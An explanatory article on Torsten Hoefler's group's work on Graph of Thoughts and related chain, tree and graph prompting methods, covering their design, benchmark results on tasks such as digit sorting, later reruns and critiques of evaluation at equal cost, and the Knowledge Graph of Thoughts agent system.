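# Torsten Hoefler's work on Graph of Thoughts and structured reasoning in language models

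## Hoefler's group and the prompting methods it built on

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do better on many problems when they write out intermediate steps before they answer. Since 2022, researchers have tried many ways of organising those steps. Torsten Hoefler, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, co-authored three works on the subject: Graph of Thoughts, a prompting method from 2023; a survey, first released in 2024, of methods that arrange the steps in chains, trees and graphs; and *Reasoning Language Models: A Blueprint* (2025). The method and the survey cover ways to prompt a finished model, while the Blueprint covers how to build a model that reasons without being prompted to.

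Hoefler's background is in supercomputing. He directs ETH's Scalable Parallel Computing Laboratory (SPCL), whose guiding idea he described to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2024) as "Performance as a Science", and he is chief architect for AI and machine learning at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. ACM (2025) announced that he had won its 2024 Prize in Computing for contributions to high-performance computing and to the algorithms that spread AI models across supercomputers. Asked by Russo (2025) what had earned him the prize, he listed network design, low-precision arithmetic and sparse neural networks; reasoning models came up only in discussion of what he would tackle next. Maciej Besta is the first author of all three reasoning papers and Hoefler the last, a position usually given to the head of the laboratory. On Graph of Thoughts, Besta and Nils Blach contributed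 equally, and the eleven authors came from ETH, Warsaw University of Technology and the company Cledar. The papers' claims are therefore the group's, and Hoefler's own views have to be drawn from his talks and interviews.

### From one prompt to a tree

A prompt is the text a user sends to a model. The model has learned from a vast amount of writing to score possible next words. One of Hoefler's slides has the unfinished sentence "allow a human being to come to", after which "harm" should score high and "boat" close to zero. The model adds a word or part of one, then processes the whole text again to choose the next addition. The usual explanation of why intermediate steps help is that the model can use the results it has already written to produce later words.

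In *Graph of Thoughts*, Besta, Blach and colleagues (2023) call the model's replies "thoughts" and deliberately leave their size open. A thought can be a paragraph, a whole document or a block of code. In their main example, it is a list of digits to be sorted. Ordinary software does this instantly, but it is a useful test because mistakes are easy to count and the language models of 2023 made many on longer lists, mostly by losing or adding copies of repeated digits.

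An appendix to the paper contains a sample run with the sixteen digits 0567145946258626. The correct answer is 0122445556666789.

In **input-output prompting**, the model goes straight from the input to the output without intermediate steps. The prompt may include a few solved examples (few-shot prompting) or none (zero-shot). In the sample run, the prompt included examples and an instruction to return only the sorted list. Four of the model's five answers were 012244555666789, which is in order but missing a 6. The fifth was correct. On another sixteen-digit list in the same run, four of the five answers were missing a 1.

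**Chain of Thought (CoT)** puts intermediate thoughts between input and output. Hoefler (2025) showed two common ways to get them, using a sorting task, in *From Big Large Language Models to Fast Reasoning Language Models*, a talk given in Paris that June. One is to add an instruction to proceed step by step. The other is to put a worked example in the prompt that splits a short list in two, sorts the parts and merges them. A model that imitates the example on the sixteen digits would write down the halves 05671459 and 46258626, sort them into 01455679 and 22456668, and merge those into the answer. Each step is easier than sorting the whole list at once. The error figures that Besta and colleagues report for 64-digit lists imply that CoT roughly halved the median number of mistakes compared with input-output prompting. But the model writes the chain in one go, so if it drops a 6 while sorting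 the second half, the 6 is missing from everything that follows unless the model corrects the mistake.

**Self-Consistency (CoT-SC)** samples several chains independently and selects one answer. This works because a model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can lead to different chains, and a mistake in one may not recur in the others. Hoefler's slide selects by majority vote, while Besta and colleagues describe the method as returning the best output under some scoring rule. In the sample run on the sixteen digits, four of the five answers were identical and wrong, so a vote would have picked the wrong one, while a scorer that compares digit counts with the input would have found the one correct list. (Those five were plain answers, not chains, and came from a single run, so they only illustrate the difference.) Voting helps when errors vary between chains, but not when the model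 makes the same error most of the time.

Independent chains are also wasteful. If a chain goes well for four steps and badly in the fifth, the whole chain is lost, because the method cannot go back to step four and try again.

**Tree of Thoughts (ToT)** adds that means. Besta and colleagues credit it to two groups working independently in 2023, one led by Yao and the other the work of Long alone. Each node of the tree is a partial solution, and three components work on it:

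- A thought generator asks the model for some number *k* of continuations of a given node.
- A state evaluator gives each continuation a score. The evaluator can be the language model itself, a person or, for sorting, a few lines of code.
- A search algorithm decides which node to extend next. Breadth-first search works through the tree level by level; depth-first search follows one branch down and backs up when it stops looking promising.

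In the sixteen-digit example, the unsorted list is the root and the five attempts are its children. The evaluator finds one missing digit in each of four attempts and no fault in the fifth, so the search can stop. If all five had been faulty, the search would have taken the best one, prompted the model for several repaired versions, scored those, and continued from there. If every repair had made things worse, it could have returned to one of the other four attempts. This method can require many calls to the model. With five continuations per node, a full tree has 125 end points after three levels, so in practice the search has to discard most branches early, and its results depend on how accurately it scores them.

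A tree cannot join two branches. Each node has exactly one parent, so each new thought builds on one earlier thought and its ancestors. Suppose one branch holds the sorted first half of a list, 01455679, and another holds the sorted second half, 22456668. The obvious next step is to merge them, but the merged list would need both branches as parents, and the structure would no longer be a tree. A tree search also cannot combine two flawed attempts at the full list, one with the right number of 2s and the other with the right number of 6s, so it has to choose between them.

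Besta and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limit on what ToT can do within a prompt. They point out that a person may abandon one line of thought and later find that an idea from it fits their current one. They also appeal to the brain, with its networks and feedback loops, and to algorithms, whose steps often form a network that combines intermediate results. The comparison with algorithms is the strongest argument, since merge sort does combine the results of separate jobs. The brain analogy explains why somebody might try a graph but is not evidence that a language model would benefit from one.

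A single chain can split a list and merge it again, as in Hoefler's worked example, because all the model's earlier text remains in its context. A tree can do the same if it sorts both halves one after the other along one branch. But neither offers a way to make several attempts at each half separately, keep the best attempt at each, and then combine them. Graph of Thoughts (GoT) makes this possible by allowing a thought to have several parents.

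### Instructed to reason, or trained to

The methods described so far do not change the model. A user, or a program acting for the user, supplies the instruction to reason and any structure the reasoning follows. Without that instruction, the model goes back to answering directly.

A reasoning language model (RLM) is trained to work step by step without being told to. The usual technique is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that whatever led to good ratings becomes more likely. Early examples are OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Given only the sixteen digits, such a model will typically work through them at some length, perhaps count the 6s, and correct itself before answering.

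According to *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, models at the start of 2025 used strategies like working step by step or backwards from the answer only when prompted to, but by the time the article was written most new models did so by default. The claim about the start of 2025 is slightly oversimplified, because o1 was already out. Users can still run a tree or graph of prompts on top of a reasoning model, though it may no longer be worth the money.

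### Hoefler's three eras

Hoefler gave his own account of how these developments fit together in the Paris talk. He gave it again that September in Providence, Rhode Island, with largely the same slides (Hoefler, 2025, *From Large Language Models to Reasoning Language Models*). He divides the recent history of language models into three eras by what developers were scaling up.

Hoefler's era of model-size scaling, in which models grew larger, runs from the transformer, the 2017 network design behind all these systems, through GPT-3 in 2020 to ChatGPT in 2022. Companies then had to serve millions of customers at a bearable cost, and Hoefler dates the era of data scaling from Meta's Llama in 2023. In this era, smaller models were trained for longer on more and better data. The era of "reasoning scaling" begins with o1 and its successor o3, as the growth in computing moves from training the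 model to running it. His price chart shows that in December 2024 customers paid 10 dollars for a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from OpenAI's GPT-4o and 60 dollars from o1.

On this timeline, GoT shares a 2023 entry with CoT, Self-Consistency and ToT, between Llama and o1. In the next slides, Hoefler asks where the "thoughts" will come from and turns to AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by combining tree search with networks trained to propose moves and judge positions. He then draws the same kind of tree for sorting a list. The candidate first steps include "Split into two balanced sets" and the unhelpful "Numbers are blue", and a trained model has to tell them apart. In Hoefler's account, the prompting methods showed that structured steps help, but people still had to design the structure, and reinforcement learning then took over part of the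 design. The Blueprint develops this idea in detail.

This is a useful way to explain the field, but it needs some care as history. The CoT paper is from 2022, so it came before Llama, not after it. GoT precedes o1 on a slide, but the slides offer no evidence about whether OpenAI took anything from it. The broader claim about the third era has support from the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who was closer to the events. In his Stanford lecture *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026), he also presents reasoning models as a new dimension of scaling. He points out that training costs had grown fast, while a ChatGPT query without reasoning still cost less than a penny, which left a lot of room to spend more on each answer.

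Hoefler also had reason to expect the older eras to end, since training data is limited. In both talks he quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that pre-training "as we know it" will end because there is only one internet to train on. Hoefler had made the same point to Russo in March 2025, saying that the data for training language models would soon be used up, that developers would have to rely on synthetic data, and that models would need to learn with little or no human supervision.

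The bluntest line in the two talks, which appears next to the Sutskever quotation, is that language models are "a great knowledge base but bad at reasoning". It dates from mid-2025 and referred to ordinary language models, not reasoning models. A few slides later, Hoefler credits o3, a reasoning model, with 87 per cent on a science test on which people with doctorates scored 81 per cent in their own field and 34 per cent outside it, and with a rating above 99.9 per cent of competitive programmers. Most new models now reason by default, so the line describes a kind of model that is going out of use. Several of Hoefler's public talks in 2026 have been about a different problem, the networks that connect AI processors. Carroll and Walters (2026), in *RCC at SCA/HPCAsia 2026*, report that his opening keynote in Osaka in January was about Ultra Ethernet, an open networking standard, and his abstract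 in the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Master Classes* is on the same subject.

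## Graph of Thoughts: the method, its results and later tests

In Graph of Thoughts, a new thought can build on several earlier ones at once. Besta and colleagues first posted the paper in August 2023 and last revised it in February 2024, and it appeared that year in the proceedings of AAAI, a major general AI conference. The method is easy to confuse with "Graph-of-Thought", which Yao, Li and Zhao had posted a few months earlier. Their method retrains the model, while Graph of Thoughts only changes how a program prompts it.

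### The formal model and the program around it

Besta and colleagues define GoT as a tuple (*G*, *T*, *E*, *R*):

- *G* is the graph of the reasoning so far. Its nodes are thoughts, and an arrow from thought *a* to thought *b* means that the prompt for *b* explicitly told the model to use *a*.
- *T* is the set of transformations, the operations that change the graph.
- *E* is the evaluator, a function that scores a thought. It has access to the whole graph, because some scores only make sense relative to other thoughts.
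- *R* is the ranking function. For a chosen number *h*, it returns the *h* most relevant thoughts, usually just those with the highest scores.

The main transformations are generation, refinement and aggregation. Generation produces *k* new thoughts from one existing thought, with an arrow to each, as chains and trees already do. Refinement reworks a thought, which the definition represents as an arrow from the thought back to itself. Aggregation, which a tree does not allow, produces one new thought from *k* existing ones, with an arrow from each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) introduces GoT as an extension of ToT whose critical addition is merging.

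A program around the language model carries out these steps. A Prompter writes each prompt, a Parser extracts the useful part of each reply, a scoring module grades it, and a Controller directs the process. The Controller follows a Graph of Operations, a plan that the user writes before the run and that stays fixed. It specifies the operations, their order and their dependencies. A second structure, the Graph Reasoning State, records the thoughts so far and their scores. The scores determine which thoughts are kept, but they cannot change the plan, so the program cannot split part of a problem further if it turns out harder than expected.

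### Sorting 32 digits

For a list of 32 digits, the plan in the paper's appendix has four steps:

1. Prompt the model to split the list into two lists of 16.
2. Have it sort each half five times, score the attempts and keep the best.
3. Have it merge the two best halves ten times, score the merges and keep the best.
4. Have it repair the merged list ten times, score the repairs and keep the best.

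The score is an error count with two terms. The first is the number of neighbouring pairs in the output that are in the wrong order. The second is the sum, over the digits 0 to 9, of the difference between how often each digit occurs in the input and in the output. If the input is 3, 1, 2, 1 and the model returns 1, 2, 3, 3, the first term is 0 because every neighbouring pair is in order. The second term is 2 because the output has one 1 too few and one 3 too many, so the total error is 2. The score can be computed from the input and the model's output without knowing the correctly sorted list.

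The plan takes 31 replies from the model to sort one list. In the sample run that Besta and colleagues print, the halves are the two sixteen-digit lists mentioned earlier, each sorted correctly just once. None of the ten merges was right, and the best two each lacked a single 1. Nine of the ten repairs were also wrong, one of them with ten errors. The other repair was correct, although the model's explanation for it listed eleven missing digits when only one was missing. The result depended heavily on the scorer, which picked out the one correct list in each batch that had one.

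The appendix has a separate handwritten plan for each list length, and longer lists need longer plans. For 128 digits, the model splits the list into eight parts of 16, sorts each part, and merges them in pairs until one list is left, with a round of repairs after every merge. Adding up the steps gives 71 model replies for 64 digits and 151 for 128.

### Latency and volume

Besta and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for the graph, based on two quantities. Latency is the number of steps it takes to reach the final thought. Volume is the number of earlier thoughts from which a path of arrows leads to the final one. Low latency is good because thoughts on separate branches do not have to wait for each other, and high volume is good because more material can feed into the answer. The argument gives every method the same budget of about *N* thoughts and ignores constant factors. With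 *N* = 64 and a branching factor *k* of 4, the formulas give:

| Method | Latency | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Thought | *N* = 64 | *N* = 64 |
| Self-Consistency | *N*/*k* = 16 | *N*/*k* = 16 |
| Tree of Thoughts | log₄ 64 = 3 | log₄ 64 = 3 |
| Graph of Thoughts | log₄ 64 = 3 | *N* = 64 |

A single chain uses everything but is slow. Self-Consistency divides the budget into four chains of 16, and the answer comes from just one of them. A tree with four branches at each node reaches 64 end points in three levels, but each end point has only its own line of ancestors behind it. GoT grows the same tree and then joins it to a mirror-image tree of merges, so that every branch flows into the final thought. (Its path is really about twice as long as the tree's, which the formulas hide by dropping constant factors.)

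The argument does not show whether any of this makes answers better. Volume is the number of thoughts that could influence the answer, whether or not they improve it, so a bad merge has as much volume as a good one. Real plans also fall well short of the ideal. In the 128-digit plan, most replies are rejected attempts. By the paper's definition of an arrow, only 22 earlier thoughts, out of 151 replies, have a path to the final list.

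### The experiments of 2023

The experiments used GPT-3.5, because of the budget. The group also tried Llama-2, but it usually did worse and was too slow to give enough samples. There were 100 inputs for each task, except for document merging, which had 50. The four tasks were:

- sorting lists of 32, 64 and 128 digits;
- finding the numbers that two sets have in common, with sets of the same three sizes;
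- counting how often a text names each country, by splitting the text into passages and adding up the counts;
- merging several overlapping non-disclosure agreements into one, with as little repetition and as little loss of content as possible.

The paper's headline claim is that GoT increased sorting quality by 62 per cent over ToT while cutting costs by more than 31 per cent. The quality figure means that the median number of errors on 128-digit lists was about 62 per cent lower. Shorter replies probably account for much of the saving, since many of GoT's are lists of only 16 digits.

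Besta and colleagues also ran a second version of ToT, with fewer branches and more levels. It was much cheaper than the first but usually somewhat less accurate. GoT cost about as much as this second version, sometimes a little more and sometimes less. GoT's median error was negligibly lower at 32 digits, about 61 per cent lower at 64 and about 69 per cent lower at 128. The group reads this trend as evidence that GoT suits elaborate problems.

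At 64 digits, GoT's median error was about 65 per cent below that of CoT and 83 per cent below that of input-output prompting, but it needed 71 replies where those methods need one. The obvious control is Self-Consistency. If the model wrote several dozen independent chains and the same scorer picked the best, the result would show how much retrying and scoring achieve on their own. The most unfortunate gap in the evaluation is that the group left out its Self-Consistency results, saying they did not bring "relevant insights".

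The scoring is another problem. For sets and country counts, the paper defines an attempt's score as its distance from the correct answer. A program needs that answer to pick the best attempt by this measure, but a user with a real problem would not have it. This should not favour GoT over ToT if both use the same scorer, but it gives both an advantage over methods that make a single attempt. For document merging, GPT-3.5 itself scored the results, and its scores varied. In the sample run, it graded the same merged agreement three times for lack of repetition and gave it 5, 8 and 7 out of 10.

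### The plan or the graph

GoT's advantage at sorting combines the effects of splitting the list and merging the parts. The tree search that Fricke, Malberg and Groh (2026) built for comparison in *Framework of Thoughts* does neither, and works on the whole 128-digit list throughout. A person wrote the merge-sort plan that GoT starts from, so the language model never had to work out that splitting the list would help.

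Separating the effect of the graph from that of the decomposition would require a tree search that follows the same plan, with several attempts at each step along a single branch. The paper's baselines do not include one. Its explanation of GoT's advantage begins with breaking a task into simpler subtasks. The trend with list length fits that explanation, since a model that struggles with long lists gains more from never having to sort one. Most of the gain in sorting therefore probably comes from the decomposition. The graph keeps the attempts at each part separate until the merge, which is useful but a smaller contribution than the paper's comparisons with human thought and the brain suggest.

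Aggregation can also combine the strengths of several attempts at the same complete task, which is closer to what those comparisons suggest. Document merging tests this use. As Fricke and colleagues describe it, the model writes several complete merged agreements and then combines the best of them into a new one. Sorting, set intersection and country counting don't test it, because the thoughts they merge are different parts of one job.

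In an early newsletter review, *Graph-Based Prompting and Reasoning with Language Models*, Wolfe noted that the gain from GoT was less noticeable for document merging than for sorting, and that ToT was quite competitive at keyword counting. Wolfe advised using GoT when a problem splits into solvable parts that can be merged again, and first checking whether a method that needs less computation, such as CoT, gives a reasonable answer. Later results have mostly supported that advice.

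### A rerun with tuned settings

Fricke and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, worry that the field does so little systematic tuning that nobody can tell whether one structure is better than another or just had better settings. Their Framework of Thoughts is software for running and tuning such methods. It runs independent steps in parallel, stores replies for reuse, and searches automatically for better settings. It also lets a step change the rest of the plan during a run, but only the later steps that depend on it alone, so that parallel steps don't make conflicting changes.

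They ran GoT and ToT on 128-digit lists with GPT-3.5-Turbo, using 50 lists for tuning and 50 for testing. GoT averaged 12.7 mistakes at 5.0 cents a list, and ToT averaged 18.4 at 15.9 cents, so GoT made about 31 per cent fewer mistakes at less than a third of the cost. Its lead in accuracy is half the original 62 per cent, but the saving is much larger. The two results are not strictly comparable, since the original figure is a median and this one appears to be a mean, and the GoT plan here made its repairs only at the end.

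Tuning hardly changed the comparison between GoT and ToT. With costs capped at their earlier level, GoT improved to 12.1 mistakes and ToT to 18.2, so poor settings do not explain ToT's worse result. The tuned GoT plan made two attempts at each part instead of five, and thirteen at each merge instead of ten, so extra attempts evidently helped more at the merges.

The rerun also showed that GoT's low latency depends on software that makes calls in parallel. A GoT run took 259 seconds when the program made its calls one at a time and 30 seconds when it made them in parallel, 8.5 times faster. ToT gained even more, from 452 seconds to 39, because its attempts within a round are also independent.

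### Letting a model choose the steps

Critics of GoT have mostly objected to its handwritten plan. *DGoT* (2024), a paper on generating scientific abstracts, argued that a graph fixed in advance may be too simple for a task or so complex that it wastes money. Fricke and colleagues classify fifteen prompting methods, using a scheme adapted from the ETH group's own survey, and GoT is the only one whose structure the user has to supply entirely by hand. *Agentic Graph of Thoughts*, Raggini's master's thesis at the University of Bologna, adds that this keeps people without expertise from using GoT. Raggini's alternative builds the graph during the run. It seemed to make sufficiently large models more robust on a mathematics benchmark, but it took more time and tokens. Because the baseline was CoT, the thesis can't show whether a graph built during the run works better than a planned one.

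Gimenes, Cao and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *ARIES*. They treat the thought graph as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions in which an action's outcome depends only on the action and the current state. The state is the graph with its scores, and the actions are to decompose a problem, solve a part, refine a solution, discard thoughts or aggregate them. One language model, the policy agent, receives a text description of the graph and the actions so far, writes an analysis and picks the next action. ARIES runs this query five times at each step and uses the most frequent choice. A second language model then carries out the action.

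The competing method was a fixed plan in the style of GoT. The group used an automatic search to tune how many attempts the plan made at each step and whether it pruned and refined, to keep both errors and queries low. They tested the plan at three stages of this search. All methods used Llama-3.1-405B, a much stronger model than GPT-3.5.

On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, a single direct prompt solved 77.4 per cent, the three fixed plans solved between 60.1 and 67.5 per cent, and ARIES solved 89.0 per cent. The fixed plans did worse than the direct prompt even though they used between 8 and 35 queries per problem. Gimenes and colleagues report 5.3 queries for ARIES, but a single step already involves five policy queries, so that figure probably leaves most of them out. ARIES can also repair code that fails its tests, which a single direct prompt cannot do. Still, the fixed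 plans' results show that a plan that suits merge sort does not necessarily suit programming, although programs can also be divided into parts.

In sorting, the ranking depended on the length of the list. The table gives the mean number of errors:

| Digits | Direct prompt | Fixed plan, at three stages of tuning | ARIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.60 | 0.74, 0.82, 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 64 | 5.07 | 2.22, 2.74, 3.46 | 9.15 |
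| 128 | 12.75 | 13.96, 12.65, 18.65 | 32.74 |

The fixed plan helped at 64 digits, where its best version made less than half as many errors as a direct prompt. At 128 digits, where GoT's advantage should have been largest, the best version only matched the direct prompt and the others did worse. The test used a generic plan and its tuning also rewarded low cost, so it is not a replication of the 2023 result. It does show that the number of errors depends heavily on the model. With one direct prompt, Llama-3.1-405B made about as many errors on 128 digits as GPT-3.5-Turbo made with the entire GoT plan in the Munich rerun.

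ARIES performed very poorly on the longer lists, which Gimenes and colleagues attribute largely to merging. On 32-digit lists, about 60 per cent of merges succeeded, but only 12 per cent of attempts to repair a faulty list did. Every merge succeeded in set intersection and programming. Longer lists need more merges, and merging accounted for 86 per cent of the policy agent's errors at 64 digits and 68 per cent at 128. The smaller Llama-3.1-70B did worse as a planner than the fixed plans on every sorting and set task. The handwritten plan therefore helped where people already knew a good algorithm and the model could not reliably manage a long series of merges, but it hindered programming, where the right way to split a problem varies by problem.

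## The survey of chains, trees and graphs, and comparisons at equal cost

GoT was one of dozens of prompting methods published within about two years, often under similar names and rarely with the same tests. In *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts*, Besta, Memedi and colleagues (2025) set out to give the field a common vocabulary and to compare how well the methods work. Hoefler is again the last author, in a list of sixteen. The preprint appeared in January 2024 and the journal version in December 2025, in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*.

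### How the survey classifies methods

The survey treats every method as a graph of thoughts, whether its shape is a chain, a tree or a more general graph. A direct prompt and its answer form a graph with a single node. Besides this shape, which the group calls the "topology", four headings matter most:

- **One prompt or several.** The whole structure can sit inside a single prompt and its reply, or it can spread over many calls to the model.
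- **Stated or implied.** A structure is explicit if a program or a prompt lists the thoughts and the links between them. It is implicit if a reader would have to work them out from the text.
- **Written by hand or generated.** In a manual structure, the user fixes everything before the run. In an automatic one, the model decides as it goes. Semi-automatic methods start from a predefined outline and settle the details during the run.
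- **Order of exploration.** A program can search the same tree breadth-first or depth-first, for example. The group calls this the schedule.

A further heading records whether a method uses anything beyond prompting, such as retraining, document retrieval or outside tools. The three main methods compare as follows:

| | Chain of Thought | Tree of Thoughts | Graph of Thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Chain | Tree | Graph |
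| Prompts | One | Several | Several |
| Structure | Implied by the text | Stated | Stated |
| Who sets it | Semi-automatic | Semi-automatic | The user, by hand |
| Order | No separate schedule | A chosen search, such as breadth-first or depth-first | Whatever the user's plan specifies |

The table simplifies a little, because any single prompt within ToT or GoT can itself contain a structure, such as a worked example with several steps. Self-Consistency is also hard to classify, but the survey counts it as a tree because all its chains start from the same question.

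Separating these headings shows differences between the schemes that are not clear from their names. Algorithm of Thoughts, for example, is a tree in a single prompt. The model imitates worked examples of a depth-first search, trying options, abandoning dead ends and backing up within one reply. Branch-Solve-Merge has nearly the same shape as a GoT sorting plan, with a split, separate solutions and a merge, but the model proposes the split itself. Critics most wanted to automate this part of GoT, and the survey lists the automatic design of trees and graphs among its open problems.

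### Accuracy and cost

The survey's classification is more solid than its performance comparison, because Besta and colleagues took the performance figures from the papers that introduced each method and did not run the methods against each other.

The results for chains show that intermediate steps help, and that breaking a problem into sub-questions helps most when the problem divides cleanly. CoT solved around 60 per cent of GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, about 40 points more than direct prompting. Least-to-Most Prompting, which has the model list sub-questions and answer them in turn, improved only slightly on that. But on SCAN, where the model must turn a short command into a sequence of actions, Least-to-Most reached 99.7 per cent, against 16.2 per cent for CoT.

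With trees, adding branches makes the attempts more varied and often improves the answer, but each branch costs money. Most of Self-Consistency's gain comes from the first five to ten chains. The best number of branches depends on the problem, and splitting a question with two natural parts into ten helps little. A faster method can also cost more. Skeleton-of-Thought, which has the model outline an answer and then expand all the points in parallel, made replies up to 2.69 times faster but used roughly 60 to 90 times as many tokens before optimisation.

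The group reports that papers on graph methods "universally show improvements" over chains and trees. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who propose a new method seldom publish a paper in which it loses, and they choose the tasks and set up the competing methods themselves. The group noticed one case where the competing ToT results looked unusually low, and found no set of benchmarks that all the graph papers shared. In a fairer comparison, which used similar amounts of computation, Branch-Solve-Merge scored higher than five-sample CoT-SC.

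*Position*, a review by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) of how graphs can help language models, cites results for document merging in which CoT scored 6.5 with about 3,200 tokens, GoT 7.6 with 27,700 and ToT 7.7 with 51,500. GoT came close to ToT's score with about half the tokens, but it used nearly nine times as many as CoT. With that many tokens, CoT could write several more drafts and have the model pick one.

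The 2025 text adds practical advice to the preprint, based partly on GoT's argument about latency and volume. It recommends trees for hierarchical problems and graphs for problems that combine several pieces of information. Its example for graphs is HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers depend on facts from more than one passage. It also mentions tutoring chatbots and automated theorem proving as possible uses.

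That advice goes beyond the argument about latency and volume, which does not cover accuracy. The passage also gives Least-to-Most Prompting as an example of a tree, although the survey classifies it as a chain.

### The same budget for every method

A fair test of a complex method compares it with a simple one on the same budget. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) used CoT-SC as the simple method, and it did very well.

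They compared CoT-SC with other methods on five sets of mathematics, common-sense and multi-step questions, giving each method up to about 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question. In multi-agent debate, six copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own over further rounds. In Reflexion, a model criticises its own attempt and tries again. CoT-SC generally beat both on four of the sets and matched them on HotpotQA. Three other methods, including Least-to-Most Prompting, also mostly failed to beat it. On HotpotQA, though, a method that plans before solving did better than CoT-SC when it also sampled several answers and took a vote.

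Wang and colleagues explain the result by the independence of the samples. In a debate, each round builds on the last, so the answers become more alike and a shared mistake can spread. Independent chains stay varied. If each has a 60 per cent chance of being right and there are only two possible answers, a vote among five is right about 68 per cent of the time. With a 40 per cent chance, the same vote is right only 32 per cent of the time, and further votes make it worse. (With many possible wrong answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes.)

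The main exception was the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player makes 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. For 14, 8, 8 and 2, one answer is (14 − 8) × (8 ÷ 2). With GPT-4, ToT beat CoT-SC by a wide margin even at equal cost, but with GPT-3.5 it clearly lost. The quality of the proposed steps mattered greatly. Using GPT-4 both to propose and to judge steps solved 76 per cent of 100 puzzles for about 160 dollars. Using GPT-3.5 only as the judge solved 72 per cent for about 34 dollars, while using it only as the proposer solved 38 per cent.

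Correct answers to this puzzle are rare, so voting works poorly, but any proposed answer is easy to check. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) sent GPT-4 the same direct prompt repeatedly and used ordinary software to check whether any of the answers came to 24. A single attempt solved 5 per cent of the puzzles, and a vote among 15 solved 6 per cent. With the checker, 15 attempts solved 28 per cent, 25 solved 42 per cent and 150 solved 70 per cent. ToT reportedly solved 74 per cent of the same 100 puzzles, using what Stechly and colleagues estimated was the equivalent of about 150 CoT prompts.

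The checker gave repeated guessing an advantage, since ToT relied on the model's own judgement of partial solutions. But anyone solving the puzzle can use such a checker, so repeated guessing is a realistic alternative, and it nearly matched ToT without building a tree. Stechly and colleagues attribute ToT's remaining lead to the model's easier job, which is only to propose and assess small steps while a conventional search algorithm does the rest.

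Neither 2024 study tested GoT, but they show why its missing Self-Consistency results matter, since scoring an attempt at sorting also takes little compute. GoT might still beat repeated attempts at a long list, because extra attempts don't help much if the model almost never sorts a list that long correctly.

### A graph method against two chains

A more recent study includes the comparison that GoT's evaluation lacked, though for a different graph method. Liu, Min and colleagues (2026), in *GraphEvoResearcher*, had a DeepSeek chat model build a small graph of claims while answering a question. Each link marks one claim as supporting, contradicting or depending on another. The program makes about two calls per question and produces about five claims. The group tested it on 50 questions each from GSM8K, the competition-mathematics set MATH and BBH, a collection of mostly logical puzzles.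 The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Method | Calls | GSM8K | MATH | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 1 | 76 | 68 | 74 |
| Answer, criticise and revise in one reply | 1 | 96 | 80 | 80 |
| Voting without CoT | 2 | 78 | 58 | 70 |
| CoT-SC | 2 | 98 | 90 | 82 |
| CoT-SC | 3 | 98 | 90 | 86 |
| Graph of claims | about 2 | 98 | 92 | 82 |

The graph method beat voting without CoT by 12 to 34 points. Against CoT-SC at the same cost, it tied on two sets and led on MATH by two points, or one question out of 50. Two-sample CoT-SC is hardly better than a single chain, because two answers that disagree cannot form a majority. Most of the graph method's apparent benefit therefore probably came from having the model write out its reasoning.

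Liu and colleagues then tested whether the graph itself had any effect. They reran variants of the program on stored model replies, so that only the program's logic differed. Stopping rules based on the graph and repairs triggered by contradictions changed the amount of work but not whether any answer was correct. The program had been taking its answer from the model's latest claim without using the links. Adding a step that used them corrected one answer out of 125. The model had marked a contradiction in only five of those questions.

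They expected the links to be more useful on HotpotQA, which has the kind of question the ETH survey recommends graphs for. The graph method answered 68 of 100 questions correctly, one fewer than a direct prompt. The method depends on the model to report its own disagreements, but the model had marked no contradiction on any of the six questions where it changed its answer.

This small study tests one method, whose graphs do not split a task and merge the results as GoT's do, so it cannot show that GoT's plans are useless for sorting. But it does make it harder to attribute an improvement to a graph unless the comparison includes CoT at the same cost. Reasoning models may also leave less room for improvement. On 25 MATH questions, DeepSeek's reasoning model got 23 right with a direct prompt and 24 with the graph.

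### Knowledge Graph of Thoughts

Hoefler's group has since used graphs for a different purpose. In *Affordable AI Assistants with Knowledge Graph of Thoughts* (Besta, Paleari and colleagues, 2025), the graph stores what an AI agent has found out. An agent is a system in which a language model uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task over many steps. Knowledge Graph of Thoughts (KGoT) is meant to let a small, cheap model carry out such tasks well by turning long web pages and files into short facts.

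Each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, as in "Earth, orbits, Sun". One of the paper's examples asks for a number mentioned just after dinosaurs first appear in a virtual-reality video from March 2018. The question identifies the video's narrator only as the voice actor of Gollum in *The Lord of the Rings*. The graph starts with Gollum. The model adds Andy Serkis, linked to Gollum by "interpreted by", which narrows the next search to videos that Serkis narrated. It then adds those videos and their dates, which narrow the search further.

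Two language models run the process. One maintains the graph and identifies what is missing, while the other chooses and runs the tools. In each round, a vote across several replies decides whether to gather more facts or try to answer. If the system reaches its limit on rounds, it answers with what it has. To extract the answer from the graph, it can write a database query, write a short program, or put the entire graph into a prompt. The last option suits questions that need broad context but uses the most tokens.

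The main test was GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve browsing, running code and interpreting images. With the small model GPT-4o mini, Besta and colleagues report a 29 per cent improvement in success rate over Hugging Face Agents, an existing agent system, running the same model. In their introduction, they claim that KGoT solved more than twice as many tasks. The 29 per cent figure is safer to quote, and they kept it in the abstract of the October 2025 version.

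The cost fell from 187 dollars with GPT-4o to about 5 dollars with GPT-4o mini. Most of that saving comes from the cheaper model, which any agent system could use. KGoT makes the cheaper model more capable, but the graph may not account for all of that improvement, because the system also uses voting and its own way of choosing tools.

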